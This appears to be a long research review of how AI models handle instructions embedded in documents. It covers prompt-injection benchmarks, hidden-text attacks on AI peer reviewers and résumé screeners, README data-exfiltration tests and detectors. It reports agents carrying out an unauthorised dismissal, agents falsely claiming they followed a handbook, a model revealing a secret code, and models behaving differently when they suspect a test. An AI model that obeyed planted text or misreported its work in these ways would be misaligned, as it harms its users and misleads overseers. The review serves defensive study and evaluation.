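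### Where reasoning models fail

Because a wrong answer doesn't show why a model went wrong, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the process into three stages: noticing the relevant instructions, working out which one prevails, and producing a response that complies. Kariyappa and Suh use the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering to look for the first stage that failed. They treat these steps as useful evidence but accept that they may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

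They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, separated by zero, four or eight harmless exchanges. More distance generally meant more failures, especially with rules about the form of the answer. The causes differed by model:

- Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together. On rules about form, it increasingly overlooked the system message as the distance grew.
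- Gemma also began to overlook the system message at longer distances, but failed much less often overall.
- Claude's failures on safety tasks came mostly at the last stage. Its reasoning reached the right decision and its answer did something else.

In one last-stage failure, the system message contained a secret code and a rule against including it in any response. The model mentioned this rule in its reasoning and then revealed the code in its answer.

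In a smaller experiment, Kariyappa and Suh tested whether Gemma would follow a system message to answer only in English when a later message asked for French. It kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet it was almost always right when asked directly whether the messages conflicted or whether a response had broken the rule. For Gemma, a separate check would probably help more than further explanation of the rule.

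These conflicts involved chat messages, so the results may not carry over exactly to a long contract. If they do, the gym manager should be wary of assuming that an instruction given once, at the start of a long session, still governs how the model reads section 9 an hour later.

### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks placed in third-party content, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, to roughly one attack in 480. The model also resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions.

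OpenAI produced those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so attacks from elsewhere are a better test. On 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In another of OpenAI's tests, the attacker could reach the model only through a message board that the model might find while doing a browsing task. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions.

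In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agents, Claude Opus 5 had improved most in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on Gray Swan's benchmark the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark. These figures can't be compared fairly with OpenAI's, because the companies may have used different attacks and safeguards.

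Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, about 95 per cent of attackers would have succeeded within 15 attempts. The slower rise implies that some attacks nearly always fail while others soon succeed. The average success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how a model will fare against one persistent author.

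Google made a similar claim about an earlier generation in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date and used the example of an agent summarising a user's latest emails. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B resisted 93.0 per cent of the instructions in tool text, far above the average for open-weight models.

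OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card a few days earlier. The trend in these reports is clear enough to make failure rates from 2024 or 2025 a poor guide to current models.

However, these are all measures of over-compliance. OpenAI says that its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, and it reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models did, but those requests come from users. A model could improve on every one of these measures while becoming less willing to follow a useful instruction in a project's README.

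### Tests that contain useful instructions

Some recent benchmarks include tasks that an agent cannot complete if it ignores every instruction it reads. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it encounters along the way. *AutoDojo* classifies these tasks by how much the user left unspecified and finds that only 18 are fully specified. In the other 42, the agent has to find out what to do, or some detail of how to do it, as it works. People often delegate in this way, which lets a document's author partly control the result by supplying what the user left out.

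*No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The text they encounter includes cues, which help with the task, and distractors, which ask for something irrelevant but not necessarily malicious. The paper applies six defences against prompt injection to three agents. With defences that clean up the text before the agent reads it, the agents acted on fewer distractors, but they also used fewer cues and completed fewer tasks. Other defences ask the same model to judge which instructions are relevant. These can work only if the model can already tell cues from distractors, which was in doubt.

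*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the requester has openly given a document authority. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in a fictional company with files, email and usually other services such as chat and a calendar. The agent receives a short request for routine work, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages governs how to do it. Every task has its own version of the handbook, with different thresholds and different people in charge, so remembering another version does not help.

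A program then inspects the files, messages and calendars that the agent leaves behind. Of its 824 criteria, 592 check that required things happened and 232 check that prohibited things did not. One task is to schedule exit interviews. The handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and the requester has said that those emails override the handbook. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286. An agent fails if it ignores the emails or books an unnecessary meeting.

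An agent passes a trial only by meeting every criterion. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 per cent of trials. The best configuration from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5 per cent. Strict grading partly explains these low pass rates. In the June 2026 results, which predate Fable 5, allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9 to about 46 per cent. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to authority, such as losing track of a detail or overlooking an expired laboratory result. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents complete whole jobs correctly, and is weak evidence of how often they obey the wrong person.

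One handbook allows only two named people to authorise an involuntary dismissal. A vice-president who is neither of them emails the agent, ordering it to dismiss an employee immediately. No attacker is involved. In every trial that the team examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one trial it looked for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway. In each case, the model obeyed an email that it should have held and ignored the handbook it was supposed to follow.

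Opus 4.8 failed in a different way on a $7,500 expense that needed a manager's approval. It found an approval message and looked up five people to find out who wrote it. The writer was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but in its reasoning the model misidentified the analyst as the finance controller, and it cleared the expense. Better training on how to rank sources would not have prevented this, because the model applied the right rule and was wrong only about who the writer was.

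In nearly every failed trial, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. A requester or tester who read only that report would not discover either error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that tests examine intermediate decisions as well as the final response, and record what the agent read, requested and received approval to do.

### README files that cause leaks

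When a developer asks an agent to install software, the agent's job is mostly to follow the README. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would also follow a harmful instruction added to that file. They built a benchmark from 500 real README files and gave a commercial computer-use agent access to a terminal, files and the network. The added text led the agent to send out private data in up to 85 per cent of attempts. The results were consistent across five programming languages and varied little with the text's position in the file.

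None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the added instructions either. The team also tested 12 defences based on fixed rules and six based on language models. Neither kind was reliable without also flagging an unacceptable number of legitimate instructions, so reducing over-compliance again increased under-compliance.

The 85 per cent figure comes from the most successful conditions. The researchers put the harmful text in the READMEs themselves, so the study shows what a malicious contributor could achieve but doesn't measure how many READMEs contain such text. The agent in the study also had wide access and little oversight.

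Kao and colleagues say the agents failed because they couldn't tell malicious directions from legitimate setup guidance. The two may well read alike. But an agent can also consider a step's likely side effects, as OpenAI's rule on READMEs requires, though only if it understands what a command will do before running it.

### The sixth problem

In all the over-compliance tests so far, the unwanted text is a request to the model. Howard's algebra quiz shows how text can change a task less obviously. Two assistants ignored hidden commands in the quiz but solved a hidden sixth problem. Howard made two PDF files that looked identical on the page. The second file's hidden text included an instruction to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0, requests for the solver's name and version and for a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*.

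He gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in a new session, using the same request each time and not mentioning hidden text. Neither assistant added a sixth problem when given the ordinary file. With the altered file, both solved the hidden sixth problem correctly and kept the printed problems in order, even though two of them were swapped in the extracted text. Claude explained that the sixth problem was not on the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness.

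Four answer sheets, one for each assistant and file, are enough to show that the hidden text caused the change, because the equation appeared nowhere else. They don't show how often this happens. If each assistant solved hidden problems in only half of its runs, there would still be a one in four chance that both would do so here. Howard also had no control over how either assistant extracted text from the file.

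The sixth problem contains the instruction "solve", but so do the five printed problems. All six are written for the pupil, and none is a command for an AI to depart from its task. The requester had asked for the whole quiz, and the hidden text changed what the quiz contained. A filter for commands to AI systems would have caught the request for the model's name but probably missed the algebra problem.

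The vendor could do the same with the gym manager's contract by hiding an extra schedule of "standard terms" in the file. If the manager asks for a summary of the whole document, the model may report those terms as part of the deal, even though it follows only the manager's instructions.

*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) extends this to text that gives no instruction. An agent choosing software to install reads a competitor's false claim about one product, reasons sensibly from it, and installs the other product. Many defences have nothing to detect here because they look for instructions that conflict with the user's goal. The claim is not an instruction, and the user wanted the agent to install suitable software.

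Using Howard's design, testers can keep the request the same, change one thing in the document and compare the results. They must then decide whether the requester would have accepted the difference, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, legitimate evidence influences behaviour too. Counting only obeyed commands is not enough, and counting every case in which a document influenced the model would include this legitimate influence.

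### What laboratory tests cannot show

A benchmark does not show how often a model will go wrong in ordinary use, because its designers choose the mix of documents. Half the scenarios in a test might contain an attack, while a gym manager might see one a year. McCauley and colleagues weight each category of instruction equally and say that their categories do not reflect how frequent or severe real incidents are. The results are more useful for comparing models or finding a model's weak points than for predicting losses.

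Tests with fixed attacks also overstate how well a defence works if real authors have time to experiment and adapt to it. Kariyappa and Suh gave GPT-5.3 a way of monitoring itself for conflicts between instructions. This reduced violations by 86 per cent when the attacks were fixed, but by only 45 per cent when attackers could adapt to it.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit did not test embedded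 instructions, but the same doubt applies to tests that do, particularly when the planted text is as conspicuous as an order to disclose private data. Developers may also depend on the models they are evaluating. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results.

The hardest problem is deciding what the model should have done. For many tests this is easy, because no requester wants an agent to send private keys to a stranger. It is harder when the right answer depends on the task. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which an outsider asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the model should only report the question. If the user wants the model to answer emails, the same question implies a request to reply, but a full reply might break a rule about confidential projects.

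A test can rightly fail a model for following an instruction in an email to change language if the user wanted an English summary, but not if the user asked for a reply to a supplier who prefers French. McCauley and colleagues similarly note that a system may give a tool real authority, for instance by requiring an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, and that their scenarios do not set a universal order of trust.

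Howard's quiz also allows more than one interpretation. He treats the sixth problem as an unauthorised addition to the assignment. But screen readers also use the extractable text, so a pupil relying on one could have found six problems where a sighted pupil saw five. On that reading, Claude responded well by solving the problem and saying where it came from. A stricter grader would want Claude to mention the problem without solving it.

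Doubtful labels matter more as scores rise. People who checked the many-level benchmark found its evaluation faithful in more than 80 per cent of cases, and the researchers conclude that a model could score at least about 80 per cent. The best model scored 42.7 per cent, so bad labels cannot explain most of its failures. But if one label in 100 is wrong on a test where models score above 99 per cent, a model with perfect judgement would score 99 per cent, lower than a model that repeated the tester's mistake and scored 100.

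*HANDBOOK.md* reduces this problem by using written rules. Its handbook lists who may authorise a dismissal, so a grader does not have to guess what the company would want. The team also ran each task repeatedly and revised criteria that a correct reading could not satisfy. For the many documents that come with no such handbook, which are the majority, testers could ask several people who set similar tasks whether they would want each instruction followed, and publish how often those people disagreed.

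Where people disagree, the best response is often to ask the requester, as OpenAI and Anthropic advise in uncertain cases. Few of these tests can credit a model for asking. Panavas and colleagues tell their agents not to ask for clarification and provide nobody to answer, and McCauley and colleagues give the user only one turn, so the user cannot reply.

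## Tests in which the document's author is being judged

Suppose the gym manager collects bids from three software vendors and asks a model to rank them. The model can ignore the note about section 9 and still review a contract properly, but it can't ignore the bids, because it has to judge their contents. Blocking instructions stops a vendor from moving up the ranking by adding one to its bid, but the vendor can still move up by lying about its product or describing it more persuasively.

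Most experiments on this problem use scientific papers, partly because some authors had already hidden instructions in real ones. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes these cases. Other experiments use résumés, product listings and contracts.

### Instructions added to papers

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models score 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, out of 10. They then added invisible white text containing one of four instructions that authors had used in real manuscripts. Under the most effective instruction, GPT-5's average score rose from 5.73 to 6.97, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 8.94 and DeepSeek's from 7.06 to 9.86. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12. The wording mattered a great deal, since the other three instructions raised Gemini's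 average by less than 0.7 points.

An instruction may have no measurable effect if the model would have praised the paper anyway. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a known instruction on GPT-4o, the model already gave very high ratings without it, and it mentioned weaknesses even when told not to. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used papers that ICLR had rejected, yet its AI reviewers scored the unaltered versions above the borderline for acceptance. Their authors may have improved them before posting them publicly. One of the review systems cut long papers short, which could remove the conclusion and the instruction with it, so the researchers added the instruction directly to that system's input. Otherwise, they might have concluded that the model resisted an instruction it never received.

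*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences to see whether newer models still respond to a single hidden instruction to be positive. For each model, the table covers the papers it scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. The ranges show how the results varied between conferences.

| Model | Version date | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more |
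|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65–71% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

A model's developer mattered more than its release date. OpenAI's models became much more resistant, while Google's small models hardly changed in a year. GPT-5.4 is also a stricter reviewer, so the papers it reviewed often needed a larger increase to reach a score of 8. That does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 raised its score at all for only 7 to 13 per cent of the low-scoring papers, compared with about 75 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

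Instructions can also make a review less informative. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted flaws in versions of a urology paper and gave them to three small models. Hidden text recommending acceptance raised the rate at which the models recommended it from zero to nearly 100 per cent, and lowered the share of reviews that found every planted flaw in the methods from 56.3 to 25.6 per cent. An editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would still have had a worse review. These results come from one paper, however, and from models that developers have long since replaced.

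### The same research, described more persuasively

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a progression from explicit instructions to ordinary-looking changes in presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a program to make such changes. It could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction and discussion, and rephrase its technical explanations, but could not change its data, figures, equations or results. For up to eight rounds, the program revised the paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments and kept the new version if the reviews improved.

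Average scores rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5 mini. One paper went from 3, a rejection, to 6, a weak acceptance. The reviewer first criticised it for using only two datasets, then listed the same two datasets as a strength after the rewrite described them as complementary.

GPT-5 mini was tested in both sets of experiments, which allows a rough comparison. The hidden instruction raised the scores it gave for 10 to 20 per cent of low-scoring papers, while rewriting raised them by at least a full point for 58.4 per cent. However, the papers differed, and the rewriting program had several attempts at each one. Keeping the best version may also have kept some scores that were high by chance. Even so, a model that resists instructions can still respond to persuasion.

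Most authors will not run eight rounds of revision against a reviewer's model. A single rewrite based on one round of reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by only 0.33 points, compared with 1.53 for the full method on the same papers. Persuasion also had limits, as the reviewer's criticisms became more severe in 31.6 per cent of rounds, and papers with concrete gaps in their experiments generally stopped improving at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5.

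Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested newer reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. They had models rewrite each paper in opposite directions, for example to make its claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Emphasising favourable comparisons in the results raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. The effects varied between reviewers and were sometimes reversed. The automated checks on the rewrites mainly covered structure, such as citations and equations, so some of the effect could come from accidental changes in substance.

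Presentation should sometimes affect a review, since a paper that nobody can follow is less useful. But calling two datasets complementary adds no evidence. A filter for instructions cannot separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence when neither contains an instruction. The reviewer has to ask what the new wording establishes that the old wording did not.

### A small shift near the pass mark

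A gain of 0.3 points out of 10 may matter more than it seems. Suppose an AI reviewer scores 1,000 conference papers, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5.12, GPT-5 mini's baseline in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. If the pass mark is 6, a paper must score at least 0.88 standard deviations above the mean to pass, and about 189 papers do.

If every paper gains 0.3 points, the distance to the pass mark falls to 0.58 standard deviations, and about 281 papers pass. Acceptances rise by almost half, though the research is no better. All 92 additional papers originally scored between 5.7 and 6.

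Now suppose that only 100 authors rewrite their papers, and that their papers are otherwise typical.

| | Accepted from the 100 | Accepted from the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewrites | 19 | 170 |
| The 100 rewrite, and the pass mark stays at 6 | 28 | 170 |
| The 100 rewrite, and the conference has 189 places | 27 | 162 |

In the last row, competition for places raises the pass mark to about 6.03, and authors who rewrote their papers take eight places from authors who changed nothing. If all 1,000 authors gained the same 0.3 points, the conference would accept the same 189 papers as before. Rewriting would then give no author an advantage, but any author who stopped would have a lower chance of acceptance.

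### Résumés and product listings

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten résumés for an IT support job. They compared a sentence of general praise with an explicit instruction to prefer the candidate, neither of which added any qualifications to the résumé.

When all ten candidates had the same experience, praise raised one candidate by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the instruction raised the candidate by 4.1. With GPT-4o mini, praise raised the candidate by 0.6 places and the instruction by 2.4. Removing instructions would therefore help an employer that used GPT-4o mini, but would do little for one that used DeepSeek if applicants switched to praise.

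In another pool, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek, adding praise to a less experienced candidate's résumé moved the candidate up 3.0 places, and adding the instruction moved the candidate up 6.5. If the model ranked strictly by experience, the less experienced candidates would average eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 would take one of them close to the top. As at the conference, the advantage depended on the added text being rare. In the equal pool, DeepSeek gave almost no benefit once about 80 per cent of the résumés contained it.

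Applicants can also gain or lose without trying to manipulate anything. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created résumés with the same evidence of competence but different wording, structure and polish. They tested six setups with open models and found that a setup that was good at identifying stronger candidates could still change its decisions when only the presentation changed.

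A document's author can also influence the result by changing the standard. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) includes a test in which hidden text in a résumé contradicts the employer's job requirements. A model that accepted the altered requirements could describe the candidate accurately and still recommend the wrong person.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. Some sellers used false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or embedded instructions to the agents. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all payments to the manipulative seller when it used embedded instructions. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two smaller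 models. The experiment tested two versions of the instructions, and the stronger one included false reports about competitors, so the results do not show how much of its effect came from the command.

Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later offer. A seller could therefore win business from these agents just by replying quickly, without giving an instruction or making a false claim. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

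### Warnings and checks for hidden text

The easiest safeguard is to warn the model. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models recommend whether to accept each of 180 medical manuscripts, then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite. The models reversed 84.4 per cent of their recommendations, and 76.8 per cent when the user told them to disregard any such text. The team concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

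That conclusion is too pessimistic for the case that matters most, in which the hidden instruction asks for acceptance. The models had initially accepted most of the manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden instructions asked for rejection, which an author has no reason to want. For the other 77, the warning cut reversals from 58 (75 per cent) to 31 (40 per cent), a real improvement but far from enough to rely on. Some reversals may also have happened by chance, because each manuscript had only one review per condition.

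A model can report hidden text and still follow it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61.1 per cent of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4 reported it in 98.8 per cent and changed its recommendation in 38.9 per cent.

Telling an AI reviewer to be strict does not replace warning it about manipulation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, two of the three models still recommended acceptance every time under a strict prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues found that strict instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Zhou and colleagues had more success prompting reviewers to look for manipulation, although authors who anticipated the check could partly evade it.

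A different approach is to check whether the model receives text that a person would not see. White text on a white page disappears if the model reads an image of the page instead of extracted text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built two detectors on this principle and compared them on 62,029 real résumés:

- The first uses rules to find text that is tiny or blends into the background, then asks a language model whether the text looks like manipulation. An estimated 86.1 per cent of the résumés it flagged were genuine cases. It took 1.35 seconds per résumé on average.
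- The second gives a model the page images and the extracted text and asks what is missing from the images. An estimated 92.7 per cent of its flags were genuine, but it took 24.8 seconds and cost over 100 times as much.

When both detectors flagged a résumé, they were right in all 100 cases the researchers checked by hand. When only one did, it was right about half the time. False alarms came from decorative text and leftover watermarks, and the second detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

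It is less clear how many cases the detectors missed. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden manipulation. But finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, or roughly 1,800 résumés. That is more than the 720 or so genuine cases the detectors found.

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did much worse. In a test with 100 known cases among 10,000 résumés, one found only seven of the cases and another found five. A third found 87, but more than 99 per cent of its flags were false alarms. The comparison favours the two new detectors, because the known cases were ones that both had already found. Still, a gap is to be expected, because general-purpose detectors are built to detect instructions, and over 90 per cent of the hidden text in the full collection of résumés contained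 only skills, experience and similar claims.

Comparing the visible page with the extracted text reveals hidden words, whatever they say, but it doesn't detect an invented qualification that an applicant lists openly.

### When the other side wrote the contract

Few controlled tests have one side's model review a draft that the other side has tried to bias. Ordinary benchmarks measure a different skill. *ContractEval* (2025), for example, tests how well 19 models identify clauses in 41 categories of legal risk.

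The closest study is *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), by Heimann, Taylor and Jacob of the contract-review company Ivo AI. They describe it as the first security evaluation of how AI systems take in contracts for legal analysis. They planted text in commercial contracts and measured whether detectors flagged it, but did not test whether a model reviewing the contract would obey it.

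Eleven specialised detectors performed poorly. Four flagged more than 60 per cent of the untouched contracts in a collection of 683, and the worst flagged 92.39 per cent. Others flagged almost nothing and missed nearly all the planted instructions. None was clearly better than a list of five text patterns, which flagged 0.29 per cent of the untouched contracts but found only 22.2 per cent of the instructions.

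Such detectors make mistakes on contracts because contracts are full of legitimate commands. A clause might require the vendor to delete members' records within 30 days. The clause is only a proposal until both sides sign, and then it binds the vendor. Either way, it is not an instruction to the manager's model, whose task is to report that the vendor would have this duty.

The same is true of a clause that mentions AI. A signed contract might forbid the gym to upload the text to an outside AI service. The model should point this out, but the duty would belong to the gym. If another clause required AI summaries to say the contract has no cancellation fees, the manager would still need to know about any fees set out elsewhere in it.

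General language models were much better at telling these cases apart. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the untouched contracts. It also accepted a harmless request for AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date, which the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 80 per cent of the time. When Haiku screened the contracts and Opus checked whatever it flagged, they found 90 per cent of the planted instructions with no false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

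Heimann and colleagues also planted statements that contained no instruction, such as a claim that lawyers for both sides had already approved the terms. The specialised detectors missed these, and the language models caught only some. Because such a claim could be true, the model should report it to the manager and still review the terms, as it would if the vendor said the gym's owner had agreed to section 9.

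## Hidden instructions in peer review

Peer review provides the best evidence on hidden instructions outside the laboratory. Some authors have put hidden requests for praise in their papers, and some conference organisers have put hidden instructions in the papers they send to reviewers, to catch those who use AI against the rules. Both groups write for the reviewer's AI model. Organisers who add text to a paper count as authors of that text.

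### What authors asked for

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a good review. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Within a week the psychologist Zhicheng Lin had searched for similar wording and found 18. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin sorts the instructions into four types:

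| Type | Papers | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only, sometimes with no mention of weaknesses |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with the reasons supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Particular strengths to stress, and a few minor weaknesses to mention |

An editor would probably have most trouble noticing the effect of a detailed outline, because the resulting review contains criticism and looks balanced.

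The true number of papers is probably higher. Lin searched for known phrases and would have missed instructions worded differently. The searches also relied on authors carelessly leaving instructions in the versions they posted to arXiv. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano explains that arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files, lets anyone download them and keeps old versions. Conferences collect PDFs instead, so an author who hid an instruction only in the conference copy would have left no public trace. Many of the instructions were identical, and one author told Mamano that the idea came from a post on X.

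Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, including SSRN, or in published journals. Cases have since appeared on SSRN and in a journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an SSRN preprint in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found an instruction inside a figure. The journal version of that paper does not contain it. Taylor & Francis published a different paper with its instruction still in place, then retracted it. According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), the authors confirmed adding the instruction to a revised manuscript.

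Nobody has shown that any of these instructions changed a decision. Lin cites a success rate of 98.6 per cent for hidden instructions, but that figure measures how often models inserted a made-up citation, which is much easier to get them to do than raise a score. In Lin's own test, the instructions had no effect when the user asked for critical comments. In the laboratory tests described earlier, the effect on scores varied greatly with the model and the wording.

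One author, an associate professor at KAIST in South Korea, told Nikkei that the instruction was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would write guidelines on using AI. Another author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended such instructions as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI when the conference forbids it.

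### The trap defence

The Waseda professor's argument starts from a real grievance. The author whom Mamano interviewed had a paper rejected after what looked like an AI-written review. That reviewer never answered follow-up questions, the other two leaned towards acceptance, and the editors did not find a replacement. The author later hid an instruction in another submission, and compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules. The radiologist Bruno (2026), in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review*, likewise calls the practice a sting operation that affects only reviewers who are not doing what they should.

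Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, such as telling the model to review some other paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help their authors. Lin also points out that the author gets a good review unless somebody finds the instruction, in which case the author can say it was a test.

The trap also fails to expose careless reviewers or discourage them, contrary to what Bruno thinks. A favourable review produced by a hidden instruction looks much like one from a person who admired the paper, so the author cannot tell them apart and has no reason to complain about either. The hot sauce at least hurts the thief, whereas a hidden request for praise does no harm to the careless reviewer and rewards the author at the expense of whoever would otherwise have had the place.

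Not every reviewer who uses AI breaks a rule. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance. At a journal that allows AI, the hidden instruction would mislead a reviewer who had followed the rules.

Mamano asked the author about using a neutral instruction instead. The author said that this would have been wiser in hindsight, but that a reviewer who noticed an obvious trap could easily avoid it. This is a fair objection to absurd instructions, but it doesn't apply to discreet markers. Asking for an unusual phrase, for example, can reveal a model-written review without requesting a better verdict.

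ICML drew the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. Submitting a paper with a hidden prompt meant to obtain a favourable review from a model is scientific misconduct, but hidden prompts meant to detect AI use are acceptable. ICML did not accept its ban on reviewers using AI as an excuse for the misconduct, since an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

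The statement had little effect on the papers that prompted it. ICML learned of the problem after choosing which papers to accept, and a preliminary investigation found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. It did not revoke their acceptance because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel plans. It contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board. Other conferences went further, and one rejected a paper by Mamano's interviewee over the practice. The interviewee learned only then that it counted as misconduct, and says that the conference's policies had not explicitly forbidden it.

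ICML's wording also leaves open who may plant a detection prompt. Read literally, it would allow an author to do so, as long as the prompt did not ask for praise.

### A marker chosen at random

By then, researchers had already worked out how organisers could use hidden text themselves to detect reviews written by a model. Ordinary detectors of AI writing struggle to tell a review a model wrote from one it only polished, and they may repeatedly and wrongly flag someone who naturally writes like a model. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't rely on style. The organisers draw a marker at random from a long list, hide an instruction in the paper telling any model to include the marker in its review, and check whether it appears.

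Suppose the list has N markers and a human-written review happens to contain k of them. The chance that the organisers drew one of those k is k/N, however the reviewer writes. Across many reviews, the chance of wrongly flagging even one (the *family-wise error rate*) is at most the sum of these chances:

family-wise error rate ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + … ) / N

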